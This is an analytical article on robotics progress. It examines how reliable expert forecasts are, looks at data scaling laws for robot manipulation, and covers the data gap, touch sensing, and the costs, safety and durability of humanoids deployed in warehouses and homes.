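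### How far the scores can be trusted

The 2016 forecast for laundry came from only thirty people, and a different thirty might have given a rather different date. Survey respondents disagreed a good deal about when machines would be able to do every task. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of it within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave a 50% chance within 74 years. The people who judged laundry were also not necessarily experts on it, since Grace and colleagues had drawn them from machine-learning conferences and many had probably never programmed a robot.

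*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to appear in such surveys. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the survey's subject out of their invitation. They found only small differences between people who answered and people who didn't in measurable traits such as seniority and country, but they could not measure optimism.

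The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions are nearly the same, but the forecasts reached a 50% chance at 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

A subtler change, in how the question was asked, also affected forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which an event would be 50% likely, and others gave the probability that it would happen within a certain number of years. These are two ways of asking for the same belief, but in 2016 the people who named a year expected a wait about 29% shorter for machines that could do every task. The difference was larger in 2019. Zhang and colleagues put it at 57%, though their coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic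 scale works out at about 43%. Nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

The same survey answers can produce different dates depending on how they are combined. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also estimated when a program would beat professional game testers at all Atari games. Grace and colleagues combined their answers into a wait of 8.8 years, which gives 2025. Zhang and colleagues used another method and got late 2033. The same change of method moved the forecast for a bestseller from 2049 to 2059. The choice of method could easily make a forecast two years early or late, which is a reason not to read much into the exact gap for the 5 km race. The laundry forecast is further out and still getting later.

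Loose criteria cause a different problem, because they let people decide how to score a forecast after the fact. "Doing useful things" could cover one robot carrying one box. Holson's rules were much clearer, but he wrote that he reserved the right to be arbitrary, and he later accepted an easier version of the key task. He also gave his 18-month schedule from memory after he knew the result, and people's memories of what they expected tend to drift once they know the outcome. His January post, with its "year and three months", at least agrees with the interview.

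People who follow robotics through the news hear mainly about cases where progress was faster than forecast. IEEE Spectrum republished Holson's challenge, and its quick solution made headlines. Nobody wrote an article in late 2024 to report that robots had not assembled LEGO sets by the forecast date.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, two of the milestones in the 2016 survey had been reached by January 2022, both in games. Programs won at poker about two years earlier than forecast and at Atari more than 13 years earlier, based on forecast dates calculated with the later method of combining answers. The researchers' forecasts had implied that about four milestones would be reached by then, with anything from one to seven being plausible. Counting the milestones that had not been reached, progress was therefore roughly on schedule or a little behind. Looking only at the two that had been reached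 would give the misleading impression that AI was far ahead of expectations.

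## What made progress faster, and is there enough data to continue?

Robots began running and doing household chores earlier than forecast, but probably for different reasons. Much of the progress in running came from faster simulators, which give a legged robot weeks of practice in minutes. Household robots gained more from models already trained on web data and from larger collections of demonstrations. Cheaper hardware and more investment probably helped with both, though nobody has measured how much.

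### Pretrained models and more data

A few experiments changed one of these causes and kept the rest of the design roughly the same. One of them, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024), tested a robot arm on pouring water from a bottle into a mug. Testers scored the attempts from 0 to 1. The table shows that result alongside earlier ones from RT-2, GEN-0 and the simulated ANYmals.

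| What changed | What the team measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights from web training | RT-2's success under new conditions (5 billion weights) | 9% | 42% |
| A vision network trained on web pictures | Score for pouring water in new rooms | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Broad training on people's hand movements | GEN-0's success at three jobs | 19% | 64% |
| Thousands of simulated robots at once | Training time for walking on rough ground | 12 to 120 hours | Under 20 minutes |

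The vision network in the pouring experiment was DINOv2, which Meta had trained on unlabelled pictures from the web. The robot scored 0.00 when Lin and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed, and 0.90 when they let the robot data adjust all of them. About 1,800 demonstrations were evidently too few to train such a large network from scratch, but enough to adapt one already trained on pictures.

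The broad training data can also come from outside the web. Generalist says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings of people handling things. The successful models were all trained first on a large and varied body of data, then on a small amount for the task itself.

### Cheaper robots

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, as the Hindustan Times reported. The figures match those in Unitree's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale in Shanghai. The prospectus also gives total production costs, from which one can work out the cost per robot:

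| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Average production cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |

The price fell by 427,000 yuan but the production cost fell by only about 12,000, so almost all of the price drop came out of Unitree's profit on each robot. Unitree warns that the prices of the five robots it sold in 2023 are not comparable with later ones, because humanoids were scarce then and buyers paid a lot for them. Those five were also full-sized H1s, whereas most of the later robots were smaller G1s. The falls from 2024 to 2025, 36% in price and 23% in production cost, are a fairer measure, although the mix of models was still changing and Unitree had cut its prices to compete.

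Unitree's four-legged robots are better evidence that the machines have become cheaper to make, since the company sold thousands of them in each of the three years. Their average cost fell by 39%, from about 21,500 yuan to 13,100, though here too the models changed. Humanoid prices have fallen much more over a longer period. Ludovic Righetti of New York University told the Hindustan Times that one of his first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and that an equivalent machine from a big Chinese maker now costs around $50,000. Robot makers have been able to use motors developed for drones and batteries developed for electric cars.

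A lower price helps laboratories regardless of whose profit margin shrank. In March 2026 the G1 started at 85,000 yuan, according to Yicai's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*, about a seventh of the average price of a humanoid in 2023. This helps explain why so many of the dances and cartwheels feature a G1. It explains much less of the progress in handling objects, which came mostly from robots whose simple grippers had hardly improved.

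### More investment

*Unitree Prices Shanghai IPO, Valuing Chinese Robot Maker at USD9 Billion* (An and Huang, 2026) reported that Unitree sold a tenth of its shares in August 2026 at a price that valued the company at about 61 billion yuan, or $9 billion. The sale was due to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, and institutions had bid for more than 2,700 times the shares initially set aside for them, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The results that had excited investors came before the sale, so the money it raised can't have caused them.

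Earlier spending could have made progress faster. Unitree's research budget nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, to 145 million yuan, and the part spent on a general AI model for robots rose from 2.4 million to 21 million. But 21 million yuan is only about $3 million, which doesn't buy many demonstrations. Generalist says that it records 10,000 hours of people handling objects every week, which would take at least 250 people working 40 hours each. Investment probably sped up progress mainly by paying for this kind of work, in which case it isn't a separate cause from "more data".

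### What a scaling law for robots says

If data is what the money buys, it matters how much improvement a given amount of data brings. A scaling law is a formula for this, fitted to past experiments. Many of them are power laws:

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, $Y$ is how far the robot's score falls short of a perfect 1, and $X$ is the number of different rooms or objects in the training data. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ come from the measurements, and $\alpha$ is negative because the shortfall shrinks as $X$ grows. With $\alpha = -0.5$, for example, four times as many rooms would halve the shortfall.

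People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which they could carry from place to place without a robot. For each of two tasks, pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its mat, the team varied three things separately:

- **Objects:** between 1 and 32 different bottles or mice, all in one room.
- **Rooms:** between 1 and 32 different places, all with the same object.
- **Demonstrations:** from the full 120 for each object or room down to a small fraction of that.

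They also varied rooms and objects together, using a new object in each new room. The robot then worked by itself in eight rooms not in the training data. To keep testers from favoring any policy, software picked the next policy at random, and each policy started from the same arrangement of objects.

Scores improved with more training rooms and objects, roughly following a power law. New objects were easier to handle than new rooms, and training on eight objects was enough for a score above 0.8. Adding demonstrations soon stopped helping. In the largest set, which had 16 rooms and 64 objects, the score levelled off at about 800 of the more than 6,400 demonstrations available. The team concluded that 32 rooms, each with a different object and 50 demonstrations, were enough for tasks like these.

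Four people tried this recipe for an afternoon on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. In new rooms with new objects, the robots succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time. This is a remarkably cheap result, but each policy could do only one task, and the tasks were easy. (Unplugging a charger is a good deal easier than plugging one in, at which every policy in RoboDojo failed.)

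The last few percent look likely to need much more data. For the computer mouse, 32 combinations of room and object gave a score of about 0.93, and by the formula a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. That is 37 times as many combinations to cut the shortfall from a perfect score to about a seventh, which implies an exponent of roughly −0.5. At that rate, ten times as many combinations would cut the shortfall to about a third. Holson gave Scientific American a similar rule from experience: each step towards generalization seems to take ten times as much data.

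Nobody has yet checked the prediction of 1,191. The team fitted each curve to six points, too few to tell whether the shortfall would keep shrinking with more rooms or level off.

### GEN-0

Generalist claimed a scaling law on a far larger scale in November 2025. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes models trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained versions on different shares of this data, fine-tuned each on the same 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well it predicted the next movement in recordings that it had not seen. The error followed

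$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences in the broad training, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants for each set of tasks. It is the same kind of curve as before, with the minus sign moved into the fraction.

Model size also mattered. Models with 1 billion weights stopped improving early in training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The earlier RT-1-X, with 35 million weights, was also too small to fit the pooled data from nine robots.

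Generalist also reports that the variety and quality of data matter more than volume. This agrees with the findings of Lin and colleagues, but the company's published evidence is limited. It compared eight data sets from its suppliers but did not give their sizes, and the prediction errors differed by less than 5%.

A low prediction error also doesn't guarantee that a robot works. Lin and colleagues considered using prediction error as their measure but decided against it because it often didn't match how the robot performed. Generalist ran blind tests on physical robots and found that more broad training gave higher success rates, but its formula predicts only the error.

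More data seems to explain only part of Generalist's progress with GEN-1. Between the two announcements, the data roughly doubled, to over 500,000 hours, and the average failure rate on three jobs fell from 36% to 1%. If failures had shrunk with data as slowly as the shortfall did for the computer mouse, doubling the data would have reduced the rate to only about 25%. Generalist also used more computing power, new training methods and practice by the robots, which probably account for most of the difference.

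### How this differs from language models

A language model predicts the next token both in training and in use, so the loss in the scaling law measures something very close to the task it is used for. A robot's policy is trained to predict the movements in recorded demonstrations, but when it runs, it also has to handle the results of its own mistakes. A small improvement in prediction can therefore change the success rate a lot or not at all.

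There is also much less evidence for scaling laws in robotics than for those in language models. Researchers measured the language laws over many factors of ten in data and computation, using text that a program can score in seconds. Lin and colleagues covered a range of 1 to 32, which took more than 15,000 attempts on physical robots. Generalist's range is wider, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the data and models are private.

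For many years, language-model developers who wanted ten times as much text could download it, but a robotics company has to send people out to make recordings.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, put a number on the shortage:

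1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at everything that developers use to train a large vision-language model.
2. A robot needs data that combines video with the robot's movements, and the largest such collection made by teleoperation held about one year of it.
3. That collection had taken a little under a year to make. At the same rate, robots will have as much data as chatbots in 100,000 years.

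He credits the conversion to a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't print the sum, but it is easy to arrive at something similar. Take a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, at three quarters of a word per token, and a person who reads 240 words a minute without ever sleeping:

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{240 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 89{,}000 \text{ years}$$

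The one year on the robots' side is about 8,800 hours, close to the 10,000 that π0 learned from.

The robot side of the comparison soon went out of date. GEN-0's 270,000 hours of data equal 31 years, and GEN-1's 500,000 equal 57. At 10,000 new hours a week, Generalist would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total, which is still impractical but only about a sixtieth of his estimate. By Goldberg's measure, the company had 0.03% of the data it needed when it announced GEN-0, but the announcement has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Goldberg repeated his argument two months later in an interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

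The weaker part of the argument is its target of 100,000 years of data. Language models happened to use that much, but nobody has shown that a robot needs the same number of hours. An hour of video from a moving robot contains far more data than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Robots can also start from a model already trained on the 100,000 years of text and pictures.

Another way to estimate the data needed is to start from single tasks. If the prediction for the computer mouse is right, a score of 0.99 takes 1,191 rooms with 50 demonstrations each, or about 60,000 demonstrations. At an assumed 15 seconds each, that is 248 hours. A thousand such tasks would take 248,000 hours, or 28 years, and Generalist already has more than that. This estimate is almost certainly too low for a general-purpose robot, because the mouse task is easy, the prediction is untested, and people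 will want the robot to do tasks outside the thousand. Still, two reasonable methods give 28 years and 100,000 years, so nobody really knows how much data is enough.

### What a fleet could collect

Robots could collect the data themselves while they work. Goldberg's 100,000 years equal 876 million hours, and the table shows how long various fleets would take to record that many hours.

| Who records | Hours per year | Years needed |
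|---|---|---|
| Generalist, at 10,000 hours a week | 520,000 | About 1,700 |
| Every humanoid that Unitree sold from 2023 to 2025, 10 hours a day | 20.6 million | 43 |
| 10,000 robots, 10 hours a day | 36.5 million | 24 |
| 100,000 robots, 10 hours a day | 365 million | 2.4 |

A Californian robotics executive estimated, according to the Hindustan Times, that 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube gains videos. That looks too optimistic, since YouTube has for years reported uploads of around 500 hours a minute, three times what 10,000 robots could record running nonstop. Even so, 24 years is far shorter than 100,000 years.

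The fleet is difficult to get because people will buy 10,000 general-purpose robots only if the robots are useful, and the data is supposed to make them useful. Until then, a company could have people operate the robots remotely, but 10,000 robots working 10 hours a day would need about 12,500 operators every day, each working an eight-hour shift.

Most of the hours would also resemble one another. A robot that spends a year in one kitchen records the same mugs thousands of times, and experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that repetitions after the first 50 or so add very little. Ambi's machines have recorded 22 years of data in four years, from more than 100 million packages. They work by themselves, except for a few times an hour when they drop a package and a person helps. All of that data comes from moving packages, and Goldberg claims only that it helped the company move into related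 jobs, such as stacking them.

He recommends that engineers combine learned policies with hand-written software that is reliable enough for a narrow job, put the robots to work, and widen the job as the data accumulates. He accepts that policies learned entirely from data will eventually win and disputes only how soon. He has a company that works this way, so he isn't neutral. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among leading roboticists about whether to rely on more data or on this older kind of engineering.

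### Simulation, video and wearable devices

Simulated practice costs almost nothing per hour, and it closed the data gap for walking. Goldberg thinks it won't do the same for hands soon, because an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Some developers are therefore training "world models" to replace simulators with hand-written physics. These networks learn from recordings to generate interactive video of a scene. According to the Hindustan Times, they work poorly in situations outside their training data, so people still have to record those situations.

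Video of people is plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds 35,000 years of video, which is probably low, but he considers it close to useless for training robots because software can't recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. Video that people record for training, with head-mounted cameras, is more promising. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that when its team increased such recordings from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the error in predicting people's movements fell by about the same amount with each doubling, and robots trained on more of the data handled objects better. The measurements fit this pattern almost perfectly, but the error can't keep falling by the same amount indefinitely because it can't go below zero.

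In *HumanEgo* (2026), a policy trained on 30 minutes of human video succeeded 95% of the time at serving bread, compared with 65% for the same design trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. People using their own hands move more smoothly and pause less than people steering a robot, so each minute of video contains more useful movement to copy. This was a single task, but if video of ordinary people can replace most robot data, the supply is limited by how many people will wear a camera rather than by how many robots exist.

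Wearable devices avoid some of the guesswork about fingers. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes Generalist's "data hands", a pair of pincers that people wear while they work. The pincers record video and their own movements, and they resemble a robot's gripper closely enough that the software needn't translate from five fingers to two. Generalist says that GEN-1's broad training used no robot data. This is the strongest evidence so far for any of the shortcuts, though it comes from the developer and concerns a few repetitive jobs.

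Other companies pay for variety more directly. The Hindustan Times describes Asimov, a San Francisco start-up that pays people to wear sensors at work and sometimes covers their whole salary. It also runs a cleaning service whose cleaners wear sensors. The first three hours in a new home are free, and later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because a second recording of the same home is worth less. In Shanghai, AgiBot has built a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" that includes a mock convenience store, where people teleoperate robots through everyday tasks. The factory can run all day, but the variety of its settings is limited to the rooms AgiBot builds.

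### Does the data leave out touch?

More of the same recordings won't help if they lack something essential, and Rodney Brooks thinks they do. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* starts from the three great successes of learning from raw data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He argues that in each case engineers had first put the data into a form that suited the human senses or human language. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Cameras store pictures as grids, and the filters of a convolutional network imitate cells in an animal's visual cortex. Writing had already divided language into pieces.

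Nothing similar exists for touch. People have never been able to record a touch and play it back to someone else, so there is no archive to learn from and no agreement about what a recording should contain. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Video contains none of the information these receptors provide, and teleoperation passes on very little of it.

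Brooks illustrates the point with films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops matches, fumbles, and takes about four times as long. The films show that touch matters to people, but she still lit the match, even though she had relied on touch all her life and had no practice managing without it. A robot that took 28 seconds would pass under Holson's rules.

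Holson had agreed with Brooks, who quotes Holson's list of what teleoperation leaves out. (The two worked together at Brooks's company, which makes wheeled warehouse robots and so competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.) Then Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors. According to Holson, a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, records how much things bend, and the policy learns to infer the force from that.

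The physics is simple. A soft fingertip behaves roughly like a spring, so the force $F$ is its stiffness $k$ times the distance $x$ by which it is squashed:

$$F = kx$$

If the rubber gives by 1 mm for every 2 newtons and the camera can detect a change of 0.2 mm, the robot can judge its grip to within 0.4 newtons. That would be accurate enough for a peach that slips at 2 newtons and bruises at 10. This method also works for hard objects such as keys, because the rubber bends even if the object doesn't. It fails when the hand hides the point of contact from the camera, as when someone feels for keys in a pocket, and an ordinary camera is too slow to detect the vibrations of a slip. Holson himself told Scientific American that whether cameras are enough is still "the big question".

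If turning a key counts as dexterous, his observation refutes the strong version of Brooks's argument, that camera data "can't possibly be enough" for dexterity. But those robots were slow and failed about half the time, so it doesn't show that cameras are enough for human speed and reliability.

A laboratory could settle much of this by training two policies on the same robot with the same demonstrations, one using only cameras and the other using cameras and touch sensors, and comparing them as the number of demonstrations grows. The tests would need to include objects absent from the demonstrations, tasks with contact that the cameras can't see, and tasks with a tight time limit. If the camera-only policy caught up with more data, touch sensors would be helpful but not necessary. Brooks would be right if it levelled off while the other kept improving, and more video would not fix the problem.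 Equipment for such a test is starting to appear. Brooks describes a device from MIT that holds a robot hand with touch sensors about 10 cm from the wearer's own hand, so that the two move together and the sensors record what the robot hand touches.

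## How long does it take to get from a demonstration to everyday work?

To win one of Holson's medals, a robot had to turn a key once on film. A warehouse robot has to repeat its task thousands of times a week without hurting anyone or breaking down, and the work has to be worth what the robot costs. Makers have sold tens of thousands of humanoids, but very few have a public record of such work.

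### How many humanoids are working?

Alex Zhou, whose company LinkerBot makes robot hands, estimates that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. He told Bloomberg that only a few thousand were doing any work and most of the others were for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog post.

Helen Fang of the bank HSBC expects Chinese makers to ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025. If most of the 20,000 shipped in 2025 were Chinese, that would mean roughly 50,000. She puts half of the demand in factories, 30% in government and private programmes, and 20% in exhibitions and demonstrations. This split is hard to reconcile with a count by the research firm Counterpoint, reported by the Hindustan Times, in which entertainment, data collection and research made up more than 60% of shipments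 in the first half of 2026. Perhaps Fang counts a robot that records training data in a factory as factory demand, while Counterpoint counts it as data collection.

The table lists some of the better-documented jobs. GXO is a logistics company, and Schaeffler makes car parts and has invested in Agility Robotics, which makes Digit.

| Robot and place | Task | Robots | Reported work | Human help | Who reports it |
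|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO warehouse in Georgia | Moving totes (plastic crates) | 3 | Over 100,000 totes since June 2024 | Not published | Agility and GXO |
| Digit, Schaeffler's US plants | Factory work | 3 or 8 | 8-hour daily shifts at one plant | Not published | Schaeffler says 3 robots, Agility says 8 |
| Digit, Toyota in Canada | Factory work | 7 contracted, 3 being installed in April 2026 | Not given | Not published | Press reports |
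| Galbot's robot, Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse | Moving boxes from a shelf to a chute | 1 seen | About 40 seconds per item | Training for each new item | A visiting journalist |
| PIABOT's G2, car-parts trial | Handling a seat-belt component | Not given | 2,283 tasks in 8 hours without an error | Not given | Unclear |

GXO's warehouse is the strongest case because a customer confirms it. But 100,000 totes in about 28 months is only about 120 a day, or 40 for each of three robots. The real rate may be higher, since the companies say "more than 100,000" and the number of robots may have changed. Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task", which excludes time when a robot was stopped. Nexithon Technologies points out that nobody publishes Digit's totes per hour, its downtime or how often a person has to step in.

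Estimates of how many Digits are in use vary widely. Jacobs wrote in late 2025, in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, that Agility had deployed hundreds. New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, estimates about 75 in its *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, which is also the source for the daily shifts at Schaeffler. The lower figure seems more likely, because Agility has nine customer sites and the known customers have fewer than ten robots each. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total, about as many as one person would work in 31 years at a full-time job.

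Agility's accounts also suggest the business is still tiny. Its revenue was about $1.8 million in 2025, and over half of that reportedly came from five robots that one of its own investors bought, according to da Costa, in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $174,362. At the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model, Digit 5, that equals the income from renting out between three and four robots for those six months. Current contracts may be priced differently, and some customers may still be on free or discounted trials.

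Demand appears to be growing. Agility Robotics (2026) announced that GXO would put Digits in two more warehouses from early 2027. GXO has used the robot for two years, so its repeat order is better evidence than a film. Agility also cites more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, but GeekWire reports that these come from a single three-year contract for 1,000 robots, and the customer is a related party. According to DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu*, the contract depends on the robot's speed, uptime and accuracy in placing objects. Agility has built about ten Digit 5s so far.

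Galbot's robot handled about 90 boxes an hour when a journalist from Understanding AI saw it in May 2026, though the company said newer installations were twice as fast. It needed about five minutes of training for every new product. That is manageable for a warehouse that adds a few products a week, but it would soon become tiresome in a household. Companies tend to choose jobs that vary too much for ordinary automation but that today's robot policies can still handle. Many involve moving rigid objects, packing boxes or folding clothes.

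There is less evidence of everyday work from two of the best-known makers, Figure and Tesla. *1X NEO Humanoid* (Dr. Web, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid took part in a 24-hour pilot at BMW, but a pilot is a test rather than regular work. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla doesn't expect to deliver Optimus to other companies until around the end of 2027. Elon Musk told investors in October that the hands, durability and AI still needed work. Tesla has started early production on a line designed for a million robots a year, but Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate because parts of the design are still changing.

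### Robots in homes

1X began taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, at about $20,000 or roughly $500 a month. 1X (2026) says it sold its whole first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. It began full-scale production in California in April 2026. 1X sent the robots it was then making to its laboratory and its own home tests, and planned to start delivering to customers later that year.

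It is unclear whether any customer had received a NEO by November, when SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* still referred to the first owners in the future tense. Customers outside the United States will have to wait until at least 2027. 1X told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children can't join the testing programme planned for late 2026.

Teleoperation is part of the product. NEO is meant to do basic chores by itself, but for anything it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session with an "expert", a 1X employee in the United States who sees through the robot's cameras and controls it with a virtual-reality headset. Each session also provides training data. The expert can connect only when the owner allows it, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners put rooms off limits,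 although NEO then can't clean them at all.

In an early press test, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. According to SMARTmania, a person steered it throughout. Training on such sessions could make NEO more independent but not necessarily much faster, because a policy trained only to imitate tends to work at the speed of its demonstrations.

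The cost of this help depends on how often owners need it. If 10,000 owners each book an hour a week, 1X needs about 250 experts working 40 hours each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that costs less than $90 a month per robot, which a $500 subscription could cover. Eight hours a week would cost about $700, more than the subscription. So 1X can afford to ship a robot that sometimes needs a person, but would lose money on one that needs a person for most of its chores.

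In a January 2026 review of the industry, Brooks wrote that every current plan for humanoids in customers' homes involved a remote operator. Tau Robotics brings a humanoid to homes in San Francisco and charges $60 an hour for cleaning, according to the Hindustan Times. A company that sends its own robot can send someone to fix it, and it doesn't have to convince a family that a $20,000 machine will still work next year.

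### What happens when a walking robot loses power

Industrial robots have a red emergency button that cuts the power to their motors. On Brooks's earlier factory robots, Baxter and Sawyer, cutting the power could have dropped an arm onto somebody, so his company used the current that a falling arm generates in its motors to brake the arm. A walking humanoid stays upright by constantly making small corrections, so cutting its power may make it fall. Brooks writes that nobody has yet invented an equivalent brake for humanoids.

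The energy released in a fall is

$$E = mgh$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is gravity and $h$ is how far its centre of mass drops. NEO weighs 30 kg and is 168 cm tall. If its centre of mass is halfway up and drops to the floor, the fall releases about 30 × 9.8 × 0.84 = 247 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from five metres. Optimus weighs about 57 kg and is slightly taller, so its fall would release almost twice as much. Only part of this energy would go into a person standing nearby, but it could still cause a serious injury.

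1X has made NEO light and soft for this reason. But a light robot can't lift much or hold up an elderly person getting out of bed, although elder care is one of the main arguments for home humanoids.

Agility keeps its working robots inside safety enclosures, away from people. It plans to remove this restriction by having the robot slow down or stop whenever someone comes close. This would prevent many collisions, but the robot needs power to stand even when it has stopped walking, so it could still fall if the battery or a motor failed. A wheeled base is a simpler solution, but it can't climb stairs.

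### Heat and wear

Motors also overheat. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current $I$, but the heat in its windings is $I^2R$, where $R$ is their resistance, so doubling the torque produces roughly four times the heat. A robot that holds a crouch or carries a box needs a lot of torque even when it isn't moving, so its motors can't cool down between movements.

A year or two ago, a Unitree G1 could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes, and then had to cool for 30 minutes to an hour. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that the improved version managed 5 to 15 minutes of work with 10 minutes of rest, according to Understanding AI. The share of time it could work had risen from at most about 14% to between 33% and 60%. This is a large improvement, but even 10 minutes of rest after every 15 of work is more than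 a warehouse would accept from a person. The G1 is cheap, so more expensive robots may do better.

Wear is harder to detect, because a robot can work well for months before a part fails. After a while at customer sites, some of Agility's robots started to fall over whenever they crouched. If a robot stood up again, its leg worked normally. Agility's engineers eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps and loosened a cable. Crouching pulled the cable out, and straightening the leg pushed it back in. Nothing was wrong with the policy, so improving it would not have prevented the falls.

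Reflex, which makes wheeled humanoids, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend every three seconds, that is about eight years of 40-hour weeks, or two years of continuous work. Musk's list of problems for Optimus includes keeping it from wearing out after a month. Machines that do simpler work can last much longer. One of Brooks's Sawyers, a robot arm on a fixed base, had run for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory when it was retired in late 2025, more than half as many hours as Agility's entire fleet had worked.

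Rare faults take a long time to find. Suppose that a fault occurs at random, on average once in 10,000 hours. A laboratory that runs a robot for 1,000 hours has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would see it 200 times a year. The chance of getting through $t$ hours without a fault is

$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of faults per hour. With one fault per 10,000 hours, this chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 hours. Engineers therefore need about that many trouble-free hours to be reasonably sure that the true rate is lower. Ten robots working 2,000 hours a year would take 18 months, and if the fault appears and the team redesigns the part, the test has to start again.

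### The machine is a small part of the cost

Jacobs reports that Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, says only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the machine. The rest pays for installation and for safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. Kelkar was describing robots in general, and humanoids might need less spending of this kind because they are lighter, but the humanoid Digit still works in an enclosure.

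Under Agility's planned prices for Digit 5, by contrast, a customer would pay about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to Crowe. Over five years, the robot would account for half of the $400,000 total. That total includes only what Agility charges, and the customer presumably also has to rearrange the workplace, connect the robot to other systems and train staff.

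Renting costs $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or $107,000 a year over five years. If $C$ is this yearly cost, $h$ the hours that the robot works in a year and $v$ its speed as a fraction of a person's, the cost of an amount of work that a person would do in an hour is

$$\frac{C}{h\,v}$$

For a robot that works one 40-hour shift a week at human speed, this comes to about $51. Adding a second shift halves it to $26, but a robot that works both shifts at half human speed is back at $51. A slow robot can still pay for itself if it works long hours, so overheating and breakdowns matter a lot because they cut into those hours.

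Agility argues that renting Digit could save a business around $100,000 a year, DonanımHaber reports. If this means per robot, each would have to replace about $207,000 of labour a year to cover its rent and still save that much. At an assumed $50,000 per worker, that is about four people, who would work 160 hours a week between them at 40 hours each. A week has 168 hours, so the robot would have to work almost continuously at human speed. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years, according to a Forbes report cited by Nexithon Technologies.

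### Are humanoids where self-driving cars were in 2015?

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote that robot manipulation now "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one. In 2016 Ford and Lyft made their promises for 2021, and Lyft's president said that owning a car would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

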